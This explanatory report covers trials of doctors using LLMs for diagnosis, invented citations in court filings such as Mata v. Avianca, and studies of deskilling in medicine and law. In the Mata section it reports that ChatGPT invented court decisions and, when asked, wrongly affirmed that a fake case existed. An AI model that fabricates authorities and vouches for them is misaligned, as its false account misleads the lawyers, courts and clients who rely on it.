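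Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The final diagnosis counted for only 2 of 19 points, so these scores are not the percentages of correct diagnoses. Graders also awarded points for listing the evidence for and against three possible diagnoses and for choosing the next tests. This gives an LLM that writes out every relevant finding an advantage over a hurried doctor who names the same disease.

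Goh and colleagues suggested that prompting explained much of the gap. They had refined the prompt for the GPT-4-only test over several attempts and combined it with the full text of each case. The physicians had no training in prompting and could use the chatbot however they liked, and 14 of the 50 had used an LLM once or never. The physicians may also have read the correct answer and rejected it because it contradicted their first impression. The trial did not test either explanation.

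Everett, Bunning and colleagues later used the same cases to test a different workflow in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 with detailed built-in instructions, so the physicians could paste in a case without writing a prompt. GPT-4 analysed the case, compared its reasoning with the physician's, and criticised each diagnosis on either list. Physicians scored 85% when they saw GPT-4's analysis first and 82% when they answered first and then revised. Without AI, they scored 75%, almost the same as in the earlier trial. GPT-4 alone scored between 87% and 90%, depending on the measure, which was not significantly better than either group using it.

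That result supports the view that workflow matters, since GPT-4's own score had barely changed. But 39% of these physicians used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The 75% also came from the first answers of the physicians who later revised them, and a second look at a case might improve anyone's answers a little.

Other later trials also found gains from access to an LLM, though rarely a team that beat the LLM:

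- *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on decisions about care rather than diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and did not outperform GPT-4 alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).
- In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, 58 trained physicians scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.
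- Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

One of these trials makes it possible to estimate r and w. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors talked to simulated patients in 260 difficult consultations. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 62.3% of consultations without the AI's suggestions and 74.6% of those with them.

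The published counts also give a rough picture of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses, assuming that any diagnosis matching a correct suggestion was itself correct:

| | AI suggestions hidden | AI suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right when the AI was right (r) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Doctor right when the AI was wrong (w) | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

Seeing the AI's suggestions helped the doctors when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. The gain outweighed the loss because the AI was right more often than not. Doctors matched wrong suggestions more often when they could see them (29 of 51 against 19 of 47), but the numbers are small, and Cusacovich and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. The benefit was concentrated in the hardest cases. In the easiest quarter, doctors did about 8 points better without AI, although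 the researchers had defined easy cases as those that unaided doctors usually got right, which left little room for AI to help.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can compare the two. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the closest medical test, deciding first brought no advantage. Seeing the AI first was better by 3 points overall, which could have been chance, and by 8.9 points (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient.

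The formula helps to explain this. GPT-4 was usually right on these cases, so if deciding first made doctors less likely to follow its advice, the advice they rejected was mostly good. Deciding first might still help when a tool is less reliable, but the trial included no planted errors, so it could not show that. There was some evidence of harm from the AI. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after they saw GPT-4's analysis, and rose in 36%.

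The trial also found that when physicians decided first and pasted their diagnoses in with the case, GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, and 3% of the time when GPT-4 had gone first. This repetition makes GPT-4's list less useful as a second opinion. Designers could avoid it by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

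### Showing uncertainty

The most direct evidence for any remedy comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and an estimate of how likely each recommendation was to be right, shown as a percentage and a traffic light. Each estimate was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who didn't.

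This approach usefully directs suspicion at particular answers. But a planted error may be unusually easy for other LLMs to detect, because none of them would have made it. When ChatGPT makes its own error, perhaps because a disease is rare or the case description is misleading, the other models may make the same one and give the answer a green light. Doctors who have learned to trust the light would then have even less reason to check. A trial with naturally occurring errors would be a harder test, and it should report separately how often doctors kept correct advice.

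### Explanations

An AI's explanations do not consistently help doctors spot its faulty reasoning, although in principle they should. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and pictures showing what the AI had based its advice on did not remove the harm. It also cites research by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Sánchez adds that many such explanations are approximations produced by a separate method after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the AI reached its answer.

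The form of the AI's explanation affects diagnostic accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI (5.3 to 19.2). Neither a bare diagnosis nor a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, significantly improved accuracy.

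Radiologists were most likely to repeat the AI's errors when it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they gave it as their own in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with about 30% when the AI showed step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so readers stop thinking of others. This is a warning for designers, because doctors also normally set out a difficult case as a ranked list.

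The headline figure makes the advantage of step-by-step reasoning look more certain than it is, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also made its diagnoses more accurate, at 80% compared with 75% for the bare answer. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases in which all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong. That smaller set left out many of the cases where AI could have made a difference. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists.

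*Trusting the Tool* cites a finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided, which may reconcile these results. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan in seconds. The debt-case tool in Los Angeles similarly linked each recommendation to a passage in the court file. A fluent paragraph about why a patient has lupus gives the doctor much less to check, unless it cites a test result or symptom in the record that would be different if the diagnosis were wrong.

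### Training

Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, but nobody has yet isolated its effect on misplaced reliance. Every physician in the Pakistani trial with planted errors had taken the 20-hour course, so the course did not prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it. The earlier Pakistani trial does not isolate the effect of training either. Its trained physicians gained 27.5 points from GPT-4o after adjustment, far more than Goh and colleagues found among untrained Americans, but the Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score and used a newer model. To find out what training does, researchers would have to assign it at random and then test both groups with a mixture of right and wrong advice.

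## Why do invented citations keep reaching the courts?

Invented citations reach the courts because LLMs produce them easily and some lawyers file them without looking them up. Time pressure and poor access to legal databases make this more likely, but it also happens at firms whose policies require checking. By November 2026, one researcher had identified 2,334 court cases worldwide involving such material. New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026, but nobody has shown that fines or court rules are the reason.

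### How one false citation got through

The best-documented example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline injury case in which ChatGPT made up court decisions about bankruptcy and time limits. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) sets out what happened. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had always practised in state courts. His firm's subscription to Fastcase, a legal database, gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

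His first prompt told ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy paused the time limit, instead of asking whether it did. He then requested supporting cases, specific rulings and more cases. One of the results was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which does not exist. At least five checks could have stopped it or limited the damage:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Opening the decision before citing it | Schwartz had only excerpts from ChatGPT. At some point he looked for the full decision and could not find it, but he did not tell the court. |
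| Review by the lawyer who signed | Peter LoDuca signed because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. He read the document for style and looked up none of the cases. |
| The opponent's reply, two weeks later | Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded the reply unread, and Schwartz supposed the cases were unpublished or hard to get. |
| The judge's order to produce copies | Schwartz put together excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed a statement attaching them. |
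| Reading the excerpts closely | *Varghese* begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man who missed his flight. |

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it wrongly answered that the case "does indeed exist".

The lawyers took ten weeks from Avianca's reply to admit what had happened. Judge Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision, according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023). He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth early on.

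The judge's warning about invented cases briefly helped spread one. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling as an example, and Westlaw and Lexis both added its text to their databases, with working links, according to UNC Law Library. They removed it within days, and both now put a warning on decisions that discuss false citations.

### What the best-known count measures

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches in Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The database itself, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. The figure of 2,334 comes from Robert's interview with Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

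A decision qualifies for Charlotin's database if the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use remained unconfirmed. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers in October 2026, only 116 recorded a professional sanction, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that analysed a download of the database.

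It can also be hard to establish that AI was involved. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer could not explain them but denied that anyone had used generative AI to write the section that cited them, and the court did not decide whether anyone had. A different tracker, run by Axis Intelligence, still listed the case as an AI incident, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026).

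Charlotin's count cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. Let F be the number of such filings, e the share that contain a false citation, d the share of those that someone notices, and w the share of noticed cases that end up in a decision Charlotin finds. Then:

number of entries = F × e × d × w

In a hypothetical example, 500,000 filings with an error rate of 1%, a detection rate of 40% and w at 50% would produce 1,000 database entries. With the same w, a million filings with an error rate of 0.25% and a detection rate of 80% would also produce 1,000. The number of entries would be the same even though the error rate is four times higher in the first case.

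In June 2026, about 720 of the entries came from American federal courts, which had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. The known cases are a tiny part of litigation. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) makes a similar comparison but points out that the dangerous false citations are the ones courts miss.

### Whether the problem is shrinking

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

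Some of the decline may come from delays in finding decisions. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, 1,390 of the 2,334 cases are from 2026 and 944 are from earlier years. But the database contained 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin must have found more than 200 of those 944 after that. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Judges may also write less about false citations as such citations become routine.

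Newer models have not always made fewer citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT. The share of invented or mismatched citations fell from around 25% with early models to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations from GPT-5.1 would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one invented or mismatched citation. Models released in 2026 may well do better, as Charlotin believes.

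A shift from invented cases to misdescribed real ones, which are harder to spot, would also lower the count.

### Which lawyers get caught

People representing themselves account for about 60% of the American entries and lawyers for the rest. By Vaquill's count, entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 law firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 39.5% were small firms of two to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%.

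Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so their lawyers would make up a large share of those filing false citations even if every lawyer were equally likely to file one. The 90% figure therefore does not mean that lawyers in small practices are far more careless. A fair comparison would need the number of court filings by firms of each size.

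Small practices have fewer safeguards. A lawyer working alone has no colleague to check citations and may be unable to afford a database that would expose a false one. Liu and colleagues cite several cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. Schwartz's firm had a database, but it did not cover the federal law he needed. Self-represented litigants are usually worse off, since they rarely have a commercial database and may not know that AI invents cases.

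Large firms may also get caught less often. Much of their work is contracts and private advice that no judge reads, and they may be better able to withdraw a faulty filing before a court writes about it. But their opponents can usually afford to look up every case, which should make detection more likely. No study has measured the net effect.

A firm's resources and policies do not always prevent invented citations. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that in July 2025 a judge removed three of the firm's lawyers from a case over five hallucinated citations. A partner at the firm, which has more than 100 lawyers, had used ChatGPT. The judge did not sanction the firm, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. When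 told that quotations in his filing did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

### False citations from specialist legal tools

Of the 114 cases in Pfefferkorn's sample, 34 named the AI tool used. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of these, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. ChatGPT's lead partly reflects its popularity. In the Texas survey, about twice as many AI-using attorneys used ChatGPT as used Westlaw's AI tools, while in Pfefferkorn's sample ChatGPT appeared three times as often. With so few cases, this difference is weak evidence that ChatGPT is riskier.

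Tests have shown that AI products made for lawyers still invent or misstate authorities. Some of these mistakes reach judges. In January 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania imposed a $4,000 sanction over eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools", according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). The lawyers had little time, because the client first contacted the firm on 15 October 2025 and had to respond to the lawsuit by 4 November, according to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026).

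In *Farris*, an April 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer admitted using Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. The federal appeals court warned that the risk of invented citations remains even with tools from trusted legal technology companies.

These accounts usually come from the lawyers themselves, who look less careless if they blame a respected product rather than a free chatbot. In another case, *Fletcher v. Experian*, the lawyer named two legal research products among her sources, but the court did not determine where the errors came from. A firm that bans ChatGPT would still be at risk of filing invented citations.

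### When several lawyers sign

American federal courts often require a lawyer from another state to work with a local one, who shares responsibility for what they file. This check failed on both sides of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes how each side's out-of-state lawyer used AI and filed invented cases in late 2025. The local lawyers had not reviewed these filings, which bore their signatures. The judge, Sharion Aycock, discovered that the cases did not exist.

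One of the drafters, Kathryn Williams, was a partner at a firm whose policy required lawyers to verify AI output. Aycock found that Williams also knew the firm's research software was not designed to produce Mississippi case law, according to Mississippi Free Press' *AI hallucinations prompt Mississippi judge to boot all lawyers from case* (2026). The other, Kathleen Wilson, said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her.

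In June 2026, Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each, Williams $2,500 and Wilson $3,500, and barred the two drafters from the district for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

A Delaware magistrate judge was more lenient with local counsel. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. Both judges treated signing an unchecked brief as a violation, but they differed on whether it deserved a fine.

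### False citations in judges' own orders

A false citation does more harm if a judge repeats it in an order, because the parties have to obey the order and other courts may rely on it. Bloomberg Government reports that in 2025 the chairman of the US Senate's judiciary committee criticised two federal judges for publishing faulty rulings. Both judges told the committee that members of their staff had used AI.

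False citations can also come from a draft order. American judges often sign orders that the winning side's lawyer has written. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that the husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted. The order relied partly on two cases that did not exist. The wife appealed, and in 2025 the state's appeals court threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

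### The English High Court's warning

In June 2025, the English High Court considered two incidents together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the court did not accept her explanation. In the other, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on research by his client. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst conduct could lead to contempt proceedings or a police investigation. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that heads of chambers and managing partners had to take practical steps.

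Clients can supply false citations in the United States too. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon dispute over a family winery in which the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. One of the clients may have helped generate them, and the lawyers did nothing to verify them.

The *Ayinde* warning did not end the problem in England. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises an investigation of published judgments that found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 involving undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, including AI-written witness statements as well as false citations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's list of suspected and confirmed British cases reached 100 in October. Days later, the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor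 had cited an invented case that apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). These counts cannot show whether there would have been more cases without *Ayinde*.

### Fines and suspensions

American judges now impose heavier penalties than they did at first, though most are still modest. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the entries for American lawyers that give a dollar figure. The largest was $110,204, in the Oregon winery case. These figures include orders to pay the opponent's legal costs, which can far exceed the fine.

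Courts can also suspend lawyers or refer them to disciplinary bodies. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers from practicing before it for six months, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. But another appeals court only reminded a lawyer to take care, despite what a dissenting judge called "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

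Penalties can deter only lawyers who realise their citations might be false. Schwartz testified that he never thought ChatGPT could make up a case. Yet some lawyers offend again after a clear warning. Wilson apologised to the Mississippi court in January 2026 and filed more false citations in a Louisiana bankruptcy case that March. Masnick writes in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that had more of them.

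Many courts are more lenient with lawyers who quickly admit to filing false citations. This should expose the errors sooner, but it does not prevent them.

### Certificates, copies and automated checks

Some courts require lawyers to certify their citations or disclose their use of AI. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. According to Ropes & Gray, after false citations in one Delaware case, a magistrate judge ordered the parties to identify any AI tool they used in future filings, mark the passages it drafted and swear that the material was accurate. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring a general certificate on AI use but decided against it.

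In federal courts, a lawyer's signature already certifies that the legal arguments follow a reasonable inquiry, so an extra certificate is mainly a reminder. Florida's approach has an advantage over requiring lawyers to disclose AI use because it applies even if the lawyer does not know that a colleague, client or search engine used AI.

Courts could also require copies of the cited cases. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to do this for unpublished decisions, which are often the hardest to find. The requirement would force most people to look for the case. But the copies would have to come from a recognised database, because in *Mata*, Schwartz responded to an order for copies with text from ChatGPT.

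Automated checking may help more, because it does not depend on a busy lawyer's diligence. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added false case summaries from earlier research, and gave AI models access to legal databases and the web. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was 55%, implying that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. In an earlier version of the results, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5 caught every nonexistent citation but few incorrect page numbers, partly because free databases often omit the official page numbering. GPT-5 is now old, so current models may do better.

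A court could use software to look up each case cited in a new filing and ask the lawyer to confirm any case the software cannot find. Lawyers and self-represented people would need free access to court decisions to respond, and a court clerk would have to review disputed warnings.

No study has shown that any of these measures reduces the number of false citations in court. The decline in 2026 coincided with heavier penalties, new rules and newer models, so it does not show the effect of any one of them. A state could introduce automated checks in randomly chosen courts first, then have researchers examine a random sample of filings from all its courts. The sample would also provide the missing error rate.

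### What clients lost

Roberto Mata lost his injury claim because the judge ruled that he had sued too late. The false citations may not have changed that result, but his lawyers used them in place of any genuine argument they could have found. In a criminal defendant's appeal in Nebraska, the court struck the arguments linked to false citations.

Some clients lose the whole case because of their lawyer's conduct. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a federal judge in New York entered a default judgment in February 2026, without a trial, against a client whose lawyer had repeatedly filed false citations. The client might recover some of the money through a malpractice claim, but that would mean another lawsuit.

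In the Mississippi dispute, the judge accused neither client of wrongdoing, but both lost their lawyers and a trial date in March 2026. An innocent opponent also has to pay lawyers to search for cases that do not exist, unless the court orders the other side to cover the cost. One Illinois firm and its partner had to pay $59,500 to the law firm that exposed their false citations.

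## Do professionals lose skill by relying on AI?

Some professionals may lose skill by relying on AI, but there is too little evidence to say how much or for how long. After their clinics introduced AI, experienced Polish doctors found fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. A Norwegian study found no lasting change, though it could have missed a moderate one. Trainees have learned more with AI in some experiments and less in others. In the one trial with law students, those who began a task with AI did better after losing access to it, but the trial lasted only three hours.

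### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Deskilling is a decline in what a professional can do unaided after a period of using AI. A trainee who has AI from the start may instead never acquire the skill. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this never-skilling, and also describes mis-skilling, in which someone learns a skill incorrectly by absorbing the AI's errors.

In a survey covered by Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of American physicians worried about losing skills, but worry does not measure skill. To show deskilling, researchers have to test professionals without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar professionals who never had it:

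effect of AI on skill = change among AI users − change among non-users

Suppose AI users' unaided accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, while non-users' accuracy falls from 80% to 77% because the cases became harder. AI use then accounts for three of the six percentage points that AI users lost.

The comparison group matters even more with trainees, because almost everyone improves during training. If a junior doctor's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% with AI, but similar juniors taught without it reach 75%, AI has left that doctor 15 points less accurate. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that losing a skill is easier to detect than never learning it, because the professional once performed well, and in principle easier to reverse, by bringing back the lost practice.

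### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen, but it was switched off on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists (doctors who perform these examinations) had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

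In 1,443 examinations without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking for adenomas. The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons unrelated to age or sex. For over a third of patients, the researchers didn't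 know why a doctor had ordered the examination.

The detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else was lowering detection in every examination. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises another published objection, that the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, as before. But these growths are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change in how often doctors found them.

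With only 19 doctors, a few people can also move the average. Detection fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The men's fall was small enough to be chance. Part of the women's fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Polish centres without AI would have been a useful comparison group, because the suspension affected them too. If AI did cause the fall, reduced attention is a more likely reason than forgetting. Doctors with decades of experience probably still knew what an adenoma looked like after three months, but they may have searched less carefully once they were used to AI helping them look.

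### The Norwegian study

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the others between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

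| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v. before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

Neither group's rate changed significantly after AI was removed, but the confidence intervals don't rule out a decline. The experienced doctors started at 28.3%, and the lower limit of their interval, an odds ratio of 0.76, would bring that down to about 23%. The study therefore could have missed a fall of roughly five points, nearly a fifth of the original rate. For the less experienced doctors, the lower limit would mean a fall from 31.9% to about 27%. A lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, since its odds ratio of 0.69 lies outside both intervals, but a somewhat smaller one remains possible.

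These odds ratios also don't adjust for changes in the patients. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors saw older patients and fewer patients with inflammatory bowel disease, and both changes make finding a polyp more likely. These doctors also had about 17 more months of practice than in the first phase. The change in patients or the extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI.

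The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one counted any polyp that the doctor judged to be at least 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to smaller growths. The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off after doctors stop using the software, in which case both results could be right. Most hospitals that buy such software will keep it, however, so their doctors will be in a position closer to that of the Polish ones.

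The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some of the endoscopists disliked its sound alerts. People who hardly rely on a tool lose little skill by using it.

### Doctors in training

In The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026), the physician Rachael Bedard describes using AI all the time in her practice but worries about its effect on her students and residents (doctors training in a specialty). Unlike her, they will not have mastered the work before the tools arrived.

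Trainees do not necessarily learn from using AI in routine work. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes a French study of eight radiology residents reading chest X-rays. Their accuracy rose from 81% to 86% with AI, but returned to its original level when they worked without it.

Courses designed around AI have had better results. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer assistance scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those with an expert teacher and 38 for those who studied alone. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* reports a trial that randomly assigned 45 first-year residents to study with textbooks, with ChatGPT, or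 with ChatGPT plus a weekly hour in which a senior doctor corrected its answers. The group with the senior doctor did best, and it had no extra study time because the weekly session replaced an hour of private study.

In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 44 students prepared better and contributed more to group discussions with a custom chatbot, but did not remember significantly more later.

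Experiments outside medicine have also had mixed results. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those who had used an AI assistant scored 50%, against 67% for the others, and did particularly badly at diagnosing errors, which is also the skill a professional needs to check an AI's work. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests, and still had that advantage a week later.

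How the tool helps may explain some of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI improved students' practice work but lowered their scores when they later worked without it. A version designed to guide students through the problems avoided most of the harm. A medical resident may learn from asking why a diagnosis fits, but probably won't learn from copying the diagnosis into the notes. These experiments lasted hours or weeks, but specialist training takes years.

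### Law students and junior lawyers

The best evidence from law is a randomised trial with about 100 second- and third-year law students, summarised in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on the earlier trials of AI in legal tasks, helped design it. The students read five sources on an unfamiliar point of property law and wrote a memo setting out the rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and were told to check its answers against the sources. Without AI, all the students then took a short closed-book test and wrote a second memo applying the rule to new facts.

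The AI users' first memos were 50% to 70% better, and their second memos were better too, although the researchers had predicted that they would struggle without AI. The advantage on the second memo disappeared when the researchers accounted for the quality of the first. In the American Arbitration Association podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped the students understand the law.

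Better notes could also explain the result. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, according to *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a Midwest Frontier AI article by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. The AI users still showed no loss of comprehension on the closed-book test, where they couldn't consult their memos. But that test had only six multiple-choice questions, too few to detect a small difference.

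Schwarcz told the podcast that there are still no data on how years of AI use affect a lawyer's skills, and is wary of giving AI to first-year students too early. In the trial's last stage, when everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI, weak drafts often improved and strong ones sometimes got worse. A partner who sees only the revised version will therefore find it harder to tell which junior lawyer needs help.

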